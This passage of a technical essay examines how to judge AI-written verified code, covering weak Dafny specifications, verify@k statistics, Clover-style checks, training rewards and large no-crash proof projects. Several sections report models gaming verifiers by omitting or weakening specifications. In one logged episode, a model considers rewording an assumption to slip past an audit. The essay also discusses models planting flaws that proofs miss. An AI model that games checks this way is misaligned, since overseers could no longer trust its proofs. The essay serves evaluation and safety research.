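However, at least three of the "strong" labels were mistaken. One method should return the elements that two arrays have in common. Its postconditions require every returned element to be in both arrays but don't require the method to return all such elements. For arrays that share 4 and 5, the specification, which scored 0.6, also accepts [4] alone. Another method should return the largest difference between any two elements, but its specification requires only an upper bound, the same flaw as in `Largest`.

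These errors are too few to explain the plain prompt's lower count. If GPT-4's 103 strong results with retrieved examples were mislabeled at a rate of 3 in 64, about 98 would remain, still nearly three times the plain prompt's 34.

The tests can be wrong too. Three specifications failed on outputs that the tests listed as correct, because someone had made mistakes when copying the tests from Python. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

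The method's main weakness is that Dafny may reject an altered output only because it cannot complete the proof, which would make the specification look stronger than it is. Lahiri reduces this risk by scoring only specifications for which Dafny proved all the right outputs, since checking an altered output should take nearly the same reasoning. But this excludes some good specifications. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, Dafny has to consider every possible divisor up to 96, which it does not do automatically. It has similar trouble with recursive definitions.

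### VeriEquivBench's equivalence score

The next method needs no tests. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, ask whether the code and specification determine each other. Dafny first verifies that the code meets the specification. It then has to prove that any result the specification allows is the one that the code returns. A version of this second check for `Largest`, whose postcondition requires only an upper bound, looks like this:

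```dafny
method CheckLargest(a: array<int>, other: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= other
{
  var m := Largest(a);
  assert m == other;
}
```

Here `other` stands for any number that satisfies the postcondition. Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because for [1, 2] both 2 and 5 are upper bounds. If the postcondition and the check also required the result to be an element of the array, the proof would succeed. Dafny uses only a method's specification when it checks a call, so the check tests whether the specification allows exactly one result for each input.

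When Zeng and colleagues applied the score to existing datasets, 76.2% of the Dafny programs from Misu and colleagues passed, compared with 61.3% of Clover's textbook programs and 43.1% of the programs in DafnyBench, which was not designed to have complete specifications.

These figures understate the quality of the specifications, because the check also fails some good ones. For example, if a task allows the shared elements of two arrays in any order, a correct specification permits several results. Lahiri considered a similar check and rejected it partly for this reason. In another example, Zeng and colleagues call the specification of a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array ambiguous because it does not state that the length stays the same. This looks like a false alarm, since an array's length cannot change in Dafny.

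The opposite error matters more for fidelity. Suppose a method that should find the smallest element returns the last one, and its postcondition says `min == s[s.Length - 1]`. The code and specification match, so the method passes. Zeng and colleagues found this problem in practice. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate of three leading models on new problems, at 2.65% with up to four attempts, but its matching pairs often implemented a simpler task than the one requested. They therefore add a second step that relies on language models' judgment. One model translates the specification back into English, and another compares the translation with the request.

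### Clover's six comparisons

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) includes the user's request in the check from the start. It takes the code, the specification and an English description, and tests whether all three agree. In addition to the ordinary proof, it gives GPT-4 only one of the three, has it reconstruct another, and compares the result with the original.

| Starting from | Clover checks | How it decides |
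|---|---|---|
| Code | Specification | Dafny verifies the original code |
| Specification | Code | New code must give the same outputs as the original on five inputs |
| Description | Specification | Dafny must prove the new specification equivalent to the original |
| Specification | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the new description means the same |
| Description | Code | New code must give the same outputs as the original on five inputs |
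| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether the new description means the same |

A program has to pass all six checks. Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each, all of which Dafny accepted. With one run of each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%). With ten runs, where one success was enough to pass a check, it accepted 52 (87%). It rejected all 240 faulty variants in both cases.

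That is a good result, but the variants come from only 60 programs. By the Wilson formula, zero errors on 60 independent cases would still be compatible with an error rate of 6%.

Some of the six checks caught far more flawed variants than others. In one group of 60 variants, the researchers weakened the specification and left the code and description unchanged. With ten runs of each check, comparing specifications in Dafny caught all 60. Reconstructing the code from the weak specification caught only 16, probably because a model that sees an incomplete specification often writes the program the author intended. Comparing descriptions caught 13, and Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions and additions in them.

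A model that misreads the description could make the same mistake in every reconstruction, and Clover would then find agreement. Sun and colleagues tested Clover on GPT-4's own output. For each of 60 descriptions, GPT-4 made 20 attempts to write code and a specification, and it produced a correct answer for 41 of them. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those 41 and never accepted a wrong one. But the descriptions were short and precise, so GPT-4 had little to misread.

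Clover also works only on programs with exactly one right output for each input, and the version that Sun and colleagues tested could not handle helper functions. Of the 50 programs that Misu and colleagues had written by hand, 17 fell outside these limits. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33 and rejected nine, six of which had real errors.

The next table applies the four methods to three cases.

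| Case | Post2Exe | Symbolic tests | Equivalence score | Clover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Sort` requires only order | Caught if a wrong output is in order | Caught if an altered output is in order | Caught | Caught if GPT-4 writes the full specification |
| Code and specification both use the last element instead of the smallest | Caught by a right output | Caught by a right output | Missed, unless the comparison with the request catches it | Caught if GPT-4 reads the description correctly |
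| Correct specification that allows several answers | May fail wrongly | May score too low | Fails wrongly | Out of scope |

For most evaluations, running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs is the best starting point, because each failure comes with a concrete example that a person can check. The symbolic tests can cover some of the specifications that won't run.

### Does this bring back the limits of testing?

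Post2Exe and the symbolic tests check a limited number of cases, and Clover compares code on five inputs. A skeptic could object that verification was supposed to replace testing, and that the guarantee is now only as good as another test suite. If a specification allows a wrong output that no test contains, the fault goes unnoticed, and the verifier will certify code that produces that output.

Testing a specification is a narrower job than testing code. A bug in code may affect very few inputs, and a tester has to find one of them. For example, a sort might fail only on arrays with more than a billion elements. A requirement missing from the specification usually affects almost every input. The flaw in `Sort` shows up with any non-empty array, so a tester could use [5] and see that the postcondition accepts [7] as the output. The tester can also choose the output directly instead of finding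 a program that makes the mistake. Once the specification is right, the proof covers the rare inputs that tests of the code would miss.

This reply is convincing when the specification is much simpler than the code, as with sorting, but less convincing otherwise. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median solution has 33, although some of the specification only states limits on the inputs. A fault may also appear only for an unusual combination of input and output. One early specification in VeriContest allowed an empty answer even when the problem had a solution, and only a test pairing a solvable input with an empty output could have revealed it. Agarwal and colleagues found that additional tests kept exposing faulty specifications, with diminishing returns, and that hacks exposed some that the official tests had missed.

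Proving a specification equivalent to a trusted reference, where one exists, avoids the limits of testing. Xie and colleagues use such proofs for preconditions. They considered them too difficult for the models of May 2026 to produce for postconditions, but that may have changed, since a newer model has proved all of VeriContest's solutions correct in Lean. An equivalence proof is also only as reliable as the reference, and about half of CLEVER's references were arguably wrong.

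So someone still has to compare specifications with requests, and one reader is not enough. When two experts reviewed the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe could not translate, they initially disagreed on 21. An evaluator whose model writes its own specifications can run the automatic checks on every accepted attempt, then have two people read the specifications in a random sample of those that pass. If they find no faults in 60 specifications from different tasks, the 95% interval for the share of faulty ones still extends to about 6%. The report should give that figure next to verify@k, along with the number of accepted attempts that failed the automatic checks.

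## What picking the best of k attempts does to a weak check

A user who runs k attempts still has to choose one. verify@k describes what that user gets only if the verifier's acceptance is enough to identify a correct program.

### A success rate the user can obtain

When a person has written a correct specification that the model cannot change, the user can keep any attempt the verifier accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers on the grounds that they never accept a wrong proof. A proof checker may reject a correct program, but then the user just needs more attempts. verify@10 is therefore a success rate that users can get by running ten attempts.

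When the tests are hidden, the user has no way to tell which attempts pass. If each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, pass@10 is 89%, but an attempt picked at random from the ten passes only 20% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues argue that engineers run a coding agent once and need it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best output. That objection is much weaker when a verifier can pick the output, because the extra runs then require only time and money.

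### When the model also writes the specification

If the model writes the specification, the verifier may also accept attempts whose specification is vacuous or wrong. Let g be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt and its specification is right, and v the probability that the verifier accepts it but the specification is not. (Some of the code in the second group may work anyway, but the proof gives no assurance of it.) With independent attempts:

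```
verify@k                                    = 1 − (1 − g − v)^k
the first accepted attempt is right         = g/(g + v) × verify@k
at least one of the k attempts is right     = 1 − (1 − g)^k
```

For the first accepted attempt to be number j and also right, the verifier must reject the j − 1 attempts before it, so the probability is (1 − g − v)^(j − 1) × g. Summing this from j = 1 to k gives the second line. Dividing that sum by verify@k leaves g/(g + v), which does not depend on k. More attempts therefore raise the chance that the user gets an accepted program without making an accepted program more likely to be right.

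With g = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the results are:

| Attempts | verify@k | User gets a right program | User gets a wrong one | A right attempt exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% | 44% | 27% |
| 5 | 83% | 28% | 55% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 32% | 65% | 65% |

At every k, only one accepted program in three is correct. With one attempt, the user usually gets no program and knows the attempt failed, but with ten, the user usually gets a wrong program with a valid proof. These values of g and v are plausible. When Vempaty and colleagues ran their own system on LeetCode problems, about a third of the fully verified samples also passed the tests and specification checks.

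The ratio g/(g + v) is also the upper limit on how often this model can be right. A stronger model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt beats it at any k. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about weak checks in general.

Ten attempts include a right one 65% of the time, but the user needs a further check to find it. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the wrong accepted attempts and none of the right ones. This lowers v to 0.02 and raises the user's chance of getting a right program from 32% to 60%. Even if the filter also removed half of the right attempts, the user would get a right program 37% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time. Improving the check therefore helps this user much more than making further attempts, which could never raise the 32% above 33%.

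### When tasks differ

As k grows, the share of accepted programs that are right stays constant only if every task has the same g and v. If these values differ across the benchmark's tasks, the share can rise or fall.

In one invented benchmark, half the tasks are easy (g = 0.6, v = 0.1) and half are hard (g = 0.02, v = 0.18). With one attempt per task, 69% of the accepted programs are right. With ten attempts, the model gets a program accepted on most of the hard tasks too, and the share that are right falls to 50%.

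In another example, the model leaves out the postcondition on half the tasks, and Dafny accepts 90% of those attempts. On the other half, the model always writes a right specification but completes the proof only 20% of the time. The share of accepted tasks that have a right specification rises from 18% at k = 1 to 47% at k = 10, because nearly all the tasks without a postcondition pass within the first two attempts, while the others often need more.

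Stroebl and colleagues found the first pattern in Python. They used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the weak check and a much larger set of tests to find the wrong programs that passed it. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with k, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and the later passes came from harder ones. It rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models.

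They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. When one wrong program did enough harm to cancel the benefit of four right ones, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if the attempts were free. In the first invented benchmark, if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number is two. By ten attempts, the harm cancels almost all of the benefit.

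There is less evidence from verifiers. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write specifications for existing Dafny code and tested it on 232 programs. Going from one attempt to eight raised the share of programs that verified from 10.4% to 16.8%. The share with a specification at least as strong as the reference rose from 5.9% to 9.1%, so the ratio between the two barely changed. The 9.1% figure counts a program if any of its eight specifications was strong enough, so a user who took the first accepted one could do worse. The references aren't all strong either, and one rejected only two of the eight wrong outputs the researchers had prepared for it.

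### What to report beside verify@k

When the model writes its own specifications, two more figures should appear next to verify@k. One is the share of accepted outputs whose specifications pass an audit. The other is the success rate of the attempt the system would deliver, counting tasks with no accepted attempt as failures.

The evaluator has to choose the selection rule first, for example "deliver the first accepted attempt". The result of auditing a random sample of all accepted attempts shouldn't be applied to the delivered ones, because easy tasks contribute more accepted attempts. In the benchmark of easy and hard tasks, such a sample would give an estimate of 69% correct, but at k = 10 only 50% of the delivered programs are correct.

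For independent attempts, the delivered rate needs only one more count per task than verify@k. Suppose the verifier accepts c of n attempts and r of those c pass the audit. If the attempts are put in random order, each of the c is equally likely to be the first accepted one, so the estimate is the task's verify@k score multiplied by r/c. In Python, using the `task_score` function given earlier for verify@k:

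```python
def delivered_at_k(results, k):   # results: one (n, c, r) triple per task
    total = sum(task_score(n, c, k) * r / c for n, c, r in results if c > 0)
    return total / len(results)
```

If 3 of 10 attempts are accepted and one of those 3 is right, verify@5 for the task is 0.917 and the delivered rate is 0.306. An evaluator who cannot audit every accepted attempt can audit one chosen at random for each task and replace r/c with 1 if that attempt is right or 0 if it is wrong. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier.

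In a repair loop, the evaluator should audit the final output of each run. The risk of a weakened specification may grow with each round, since deleting a postcondition is often the easiest way to clear an error about it.

The audit also has to differ from the check the system used to choose its output. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the wrong programs in their study if they had used HumanEval's ordinary tests both to select programs and to score them.

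Jiang and colleagues propose reliability@k as a measure of the chance that a single deliberate attempt succeeds. But their formula is the pass@k estimator, so it estimates that chance only at k = 1. For larger k, it estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### When every attempt has to succeed

For users who cannot choose among attempts, the relevant figure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, introduced it because a customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over tasks. As k rises, pass^k falls, while pass@k rises or stays the same.

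*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both figures for the same runs. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31%, meaning it solved 26 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 15 of them every time. A user who can reliably recognize a correct answer could get the 26, while someone who runs the agent once and acts on the result can count on roughly the 15.

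Consistency matters more than a single success when nobody checks the output before using it, or when a failed attempt does damage. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment, uses pass^k because retries are impractical in that work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both estimators also assume earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. An agent that edits a live database, for example, may start its second attempt with data that the first one changed.

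For code with a fixed, correct specification, consistency matters much less, because the verifier catches the failures and the user can discard them. It matters again when the model writes the specification and each user receives a single output. Then only audited attempts should count as successes, because a model that always leaves out the postcondition could have close to 100% of its attempts accepted and look perfectly consistent.

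### Verifier acceptance as a training reward

Reinforcement learning scores several of a model's answers to a task and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score is based on verifier acceptance, a vacuous attempt gets the same score as a correct one. Repeated sampling doesn't change g or v on a task, but training changes both and may raise v more easily than g, since omitting a postcondition takes less skill than proving it.

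Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Re:Form*. They trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny code, at first rewarding only valid syntax and acceptance by Dafny. The acceptance rate rose substantially, but the share of outputs with a specification at least as strong as the reference kept falling. The models had learned to leave out clauses that Dafny could not prove and to write trivial ones.

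They then added a reward for outputs that passed two further proofs. The new precondition had to allow every input that the reference allowed, and on those inputs the new postcondition had to imply the reference one. Acceptance fell slightly and the specifications improved considerably, so anyone comparing the two models by verify@k alone would have preferred the one with worse specifications.

Huang and colleagues used a finer reward, the share of prepared wrong outputs that an accepted specification rejects. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without this reward, the share rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and fewer programs verified, so the stronger specifications did not reduce acceptance here. They attribute this to the way Dafny checks calls, in which a weak specification for one method can make it impossible to verify another method that calls it. When they instead dropped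 acceptance from the reward, the share rejected rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning.

It is harder to establish whether filtering out weak specifications changes the measured gain. In Tan's first training run, where the model learned to exploit weak specifications, the held-out score rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%. On the filtered tasks, the score for a model of the same size rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training.

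The gain was much smaller, but the second run also drew on the whole vericoding benchmark instead of APPS alone. The filter removed trivially easy tasks as well as faulty ones, and removing the easy tasks would have lowered the scores anyway. The 31.1% that Tan reports for training with verifier feedback came from a third run, which used a larger model and up to four attempts per task. That run started at 5.4%, while the second started at 9.7%.

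It is also unclear how much of the 58.1% came from exploiting weak specifications, because Tan examined outputs for only five tasks at each checkpoint. In one task, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program does what the user wanted, but it is poor evidence that the model can write code. A cleaner test would compare the first run's model's gains on sound held-out tasks with its gains on faulty ones.

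Ma and colleagues combined a fixed specification with an audit for changed clauses and unproved assumptions. Training with partial credit for incomplete proofs raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate at writing code and proofs for DafnyBench specifications from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%. Unsound proofs earned no credit under either reward, so the difference reflects the partial credit, not the protection against cheating.

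Submissions that failed the audit became rare during training. But the audit looks for unproved assumptions by searching for a list of known constructs, so it can miss any that aren't on the list. In one logged episode, the model was given a specification that was impossible to satisfy, inserted an assumption, and was penalized. It then considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. The audit also does not check whether the given specifications are correct, so the 93.5% includes any program that met a weak specification.

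## From a verified program to a safer one

A program that meets a well-audited specification is safer in the ways the specification covers, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. How much this helps a user depends on the details. Those details are unusually clear in the largest recent project on existing software, in which Anthropic and the start-up Theorem used Claude in October 2026 to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash.

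### From fuzz tests to theorems

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small function that passes raw bytes to the library. An invented one for an image decoder could look like this in C:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
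  Image img;
  if (decode_image(data, size, &img)) {
    assert(img.width > 0);
    free_image(&img);
  }
  return 0;
}
```

If the decoder reads outside its memory or the assertion fails, the fuzzer has found a bug. If the function returns normally, only that one input is known to be harmless. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a statement about all inputs:

```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
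    the compiled program, run on that input in the modeled machine,
    exits normally
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, not the C source. A formal model defines what each instruction does, and the proof has to follow the program through those instructions. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

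The work took a few weeks. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports a total of 180 million lines, more than a hundred times the length of the xv6 proofs. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the xv6 proofs at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

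Proof has the greatest advantage over fuzzing when very few inputs trigger a bug. Suppose someone plants a bug that crashes the decoder only when four particular bytes have one particular value. A random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it, so a billion random tests have a 21% chance of finding it. If the trigger is eight bytes long, a billion tests a day for a thousand years would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance. Real fuzzers do better than this because they keep inputs that reach new code and vary them, but an attacker can make the trigger harder to find, for example by comparing a hash of the bytes. A proof that the decoder never crashes has to cover every input, so no valid proof exists if even one input crashes it. The failed proof attempt may not reveal which input causes the crash.

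According to OpenNET, the proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. Claude also wrote fixes, which may help more people than the theorems do, since anyone who updates a library gets the fix, whatever machine they use.

The figure of 239 is not a success rate. Claude failed to prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those targets and the proofs for targets that needed no code changes. A proof completed after a fix covers only the fixed version.

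### The conditions on the guarantee

Each condition in the proofs excludes something that users may care about.

| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| RISC-V machine code | The same library compiled for x86 or ARM |
| A model of Linux with a fixed memory budget | Other operating systems, and any way in which real Linux differs from the model |
| A single-threaded, statically linked program | Errors in how threads interact, and library code loaded when the program starts |
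| Named entry points | Functions that the tests never call, and ways of using the library that they don't imitate |
| A normal exit | Wrong results from a program that exits normally |

The processor and the linking matter most in practice. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs use a simpler C library, musl.

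Changing the C library can change a program a great deal. For the string comparison function `strcmp`, Leip counts 14 instructions in musl's version for RISC-V and 316 in the version that glibc selects for one x86 processor. A proof about the short version does not apply to the long one, even though both have the same specification.

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have now proved a security property for a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Their theorem has conditions too. It assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc starts up, before the program's own code runs. The result is still not trivial, but a reader who saw only "verified x86 binary" would not know about these conditions.

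### What the proof still relies on

Even within those conditions, the guarantee depends on software and definitions that nobody has proved correct, called the trusted base. It includes the proof checker, the model of the machine, the specification and, if the proof is about source code, the compiler.

Anthropic and Theorem removed the compiler from the trusted base by proving properties of its output. But a Verus proof is about Rust source code, which the ordinary Rust compiler then translates. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that uses only "safe" Rust and still reads memory it has already freed. The compiler should reject such programs, but it had accepted this kind for more than seven years. A correct proof about source code does not protect against errors that the compiler introduces or lets through.

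Some checkers are more trustworthy than others. The same investigation found more than 100 flaws in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the operating system. A proof assistant's kernel is much smaller, and users can run more than one. According to Lean (2026), disagreements between independently written kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. Running a second kernel takes little effort compared with producing the proof, so it is worth doing whenever the code matters.

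The machine model and the specification are harder to check, because no second program can confirm that they match reality. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified parts of libsignal, the software behind the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for ARM processors. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of ARM instructions. People therefore have to review only about one line for every 250 lines of proof. But 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and an error in them could mean that a valid proof doesn't apply to the real program.

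The usual way to check a formal description is to test it against the real system. Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, up to about 850 programs, were known edge cases. The proof covers every program that the formal description covers, but the evidence that the description matches CPython comes from tests.

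### Properties that nobody specified

This Dafny method checks a guess against a secret code:

```dafny
method Matches(guess: array<int>, secret: array<int>) returns (ok: bool)
  requires guess.Length == secret.Length
  ensures ok <==> forall i :: 0 <= i < secret.Length ==> guess[i] == secret[i]
{
  for i := 0 to secret.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> guess[j] == secret[j]
  {
    if guess[i] != secret[i] { return false; }
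  }
  return true;
}
```

The method returns the answer the specification requires for every guess. But it stops at the first wrong element, so it runs slightly longer when more elements at the start of the guess are correct. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the secret one element at a time. For a 16-byte secret, that takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 256^16, a 39-digit number.

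An ordinary postcondition cannot require that the running time not depend on the secret, because it describes a single run and this requirement compares two runs with different secrets. Researchers can state and prove properties of this kind, but someone has to decide to do so and choose a model that includes time. Other secrecy properties can also be verified. For example, Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that someone who steals a user's current Signal keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. They could prove this because they had written it into the specification.

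The no-crash theorems don't cover most of what a library is for. A decoder that returned a blank image for every file would satisfy them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs like this, where software breaks an unwritten rule about its behavior. They rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. Of the four methods the researchers tested, the simplest worked best. One had a model read the code for flaws, and another had it attempt an informal proof that the code is correct and treat each failure as a possible bug. Informal proofs give no guarantee, but they don't need a complete formal specification and can help find rules that should be in one.

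This limit matters most when the model that wrote the code might have deliberately added a flaw. If a model added a master password to a login function that never crashes, a proof that the function never crashes would still succeed. Dafny would reject the same change to `Matches`, because the method would return true for a guess that differs from the secret. Formal verification protects against deliberate flaws only if they violate the specification, and a model that can read the specification could choose a flaw that doesn't.

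Misuse is a different kind of gap between verified code and safe code. A verified encryption routine works as well for ransomware as for backups, and no postcondition about its output can rule out one use while allowing the other.

### Unverified callers and new requirements

Most verified code runs inside a larger program that nobody has verified. Dafny can check the callers of `FindSmallest` only if they are written in Dafny. If a program in another language calls the compiled method with an empty array, the proof no longer applies, and nothing warns the user unless someone has added a run-time check.

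In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents copied CPython's functions into Lean and proved properties of the copies. One function calculates how many numbers are in a range, given its start, end and step. Every proof about it assumes that the step is not zero, as does the original C code. The proofs are sound, but Python's safety here depends on all the code that calls the function passing a nonzero step.

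Announcements often leave unclear which parts of a system are verified. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly. The "chips" are parts of its mathematical design, not hardware. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, writes that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. A bug in a "verified" system is therefore hard to interpret until someone compares it with the exact theorem. The bug may be in a part that no proof covered, or it may show that something in the trusted base is wrong.

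Requirements also change. Suppose a shop uses `FindSmallest` to find its lowest price, and a later version of its database records a missing price as −1. The method will now return −1 whenever a price is missing. The proof is still valid, but the specification no longer describes what the shop needs. Changes to the code are easier to deal with, because rerunning the verifier shows whether the proof still works. The verifier can't detect changes outside the program, so someone has to review the specification whenever the program's use changes.

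### Cheap proofs and the work that remains

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues that proofs can make AI-written software both trustworthy and faster to develop. Once a specification exists, a model can rewrite the code repeatedly, and people don't have to review each version as long as the proof succeeds. Although verification has historically slowed projects down, the time saved on review can exceed the time spent on proofs if the specification changes much less often than the code, particularly now that models write the proofs.

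Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification work, agrees that proofs have become much easier to produce. It argues in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. Its example is a queue shared by several threads. Before proving anything about the queue, someone has to decide whether the goal is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations other threads can interrupt.

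They worry most about a model that writes both the formal description of a program and the proof. They cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm from the original research paper. The description passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

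Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into the proof language with a fixed program instead of a language model, because correcting one faulty rule in such a program fixes every case it affects. If a model writes the translation, they suggest running it and the original program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Andrews and Zhang did this for CPython. They tested each Lean copy on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proof, and a second agent had to approve the result.

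Both sides have a stake in their conclusion. Wider use of proofs would benefit Lean, and a shortage of good specifications is good for Runtime Verification's business. The Anthropic project has a similar conflict of interest. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, named as founders of Theorem in VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, helped write Anthropic's post. Rocq has checked the proofs, but the choice of properties and the quality of the machine model need outside review, which Anthropic has invited.

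The recent projects mostly support Runtime Verification's view of where the remaining work lies. Anthropic and Theorem could prove 239 theorems in a few weeks partly because the fuzz tests already existed, one machine model served all of them, and the property was the same every time. For Signal, the researchers needed a human-guided agent to write specifications for that particular protocol. De Moura's argument is strongest where a short specification stays fixed while the code changes, as with compression, parsing and cryptography. It is weaker for a typical business application, whose requirements are long, disputed and often revised.

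### Why benchmark scores don't predict this

Benchmark tasks leave out most of this work. Most of the programs are short and stand alone, whereas a typical system has many functions that rely on one another. Each internal function needs a specification that is strong enough for its callers and still possible to prove, and somebody has to write it. Most benchmarks supply the specification with the task. Benchmark programs also rarely deal with threads, files, failed memory allocations or the operating system, so nobody has to model them.

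Averages can also mislead. Suppose a model verifies 98% of functions on average, and a system has 300 of them. About six would be left unverified, and if successes were independent, the chance of verifying all 300 would be 0.2%. How much this matters depends on what the six functions do. If they handle passwords or memory, most of the benefit may be missing, and the proofs of functions that call them may rely on specifications that the unverified code hasn't been proved to meet.

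In their work on CPython, Andrews and Zhang had accepted 4,071 functions by November 2026, more than twenty times the number of tasks in VERINA or CLEVER, but had covered only 16% of the code that needed checking. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. A score based on finished proofs would not show that the work was useful long before it was complete.

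A low benchmark score doesn't rule out success on real systems. Large projects have special tools, weeks of computing time and experts who can step in, while a benchmark may allow a single attempt.

Four kinds of evidence would connect the two:

- **Random samples of real code.** Researchers could draw functions at random from working systems and give them to several models with the same budget as a benchmark. If the models that do better on the benchmark also do better here, the benchmark has some predictive value. The report would have to include every failure.
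- **Planted bugs.** Researchers could add known bugs to real libraries and compare how many come to light through proof attempts and through fuzzing at equal cost. Some of the bugs should break the specification and others should only break unwritten rules, because a test with crashes alone would favor proof.
- **Records after release.** For verified and similar unverified components, someone could count the security flaws that users find over several years. Sorting them by whether the theorem should have excluded them would separate gaps in the specification from faults in the trusted base.
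- **The cost of change.** After six months of normal development, researchers could measure how many proofs still pass and how much it costs to repair the rest. A benchmark task ends once the verifier accepts it, so its score contains no information about this.
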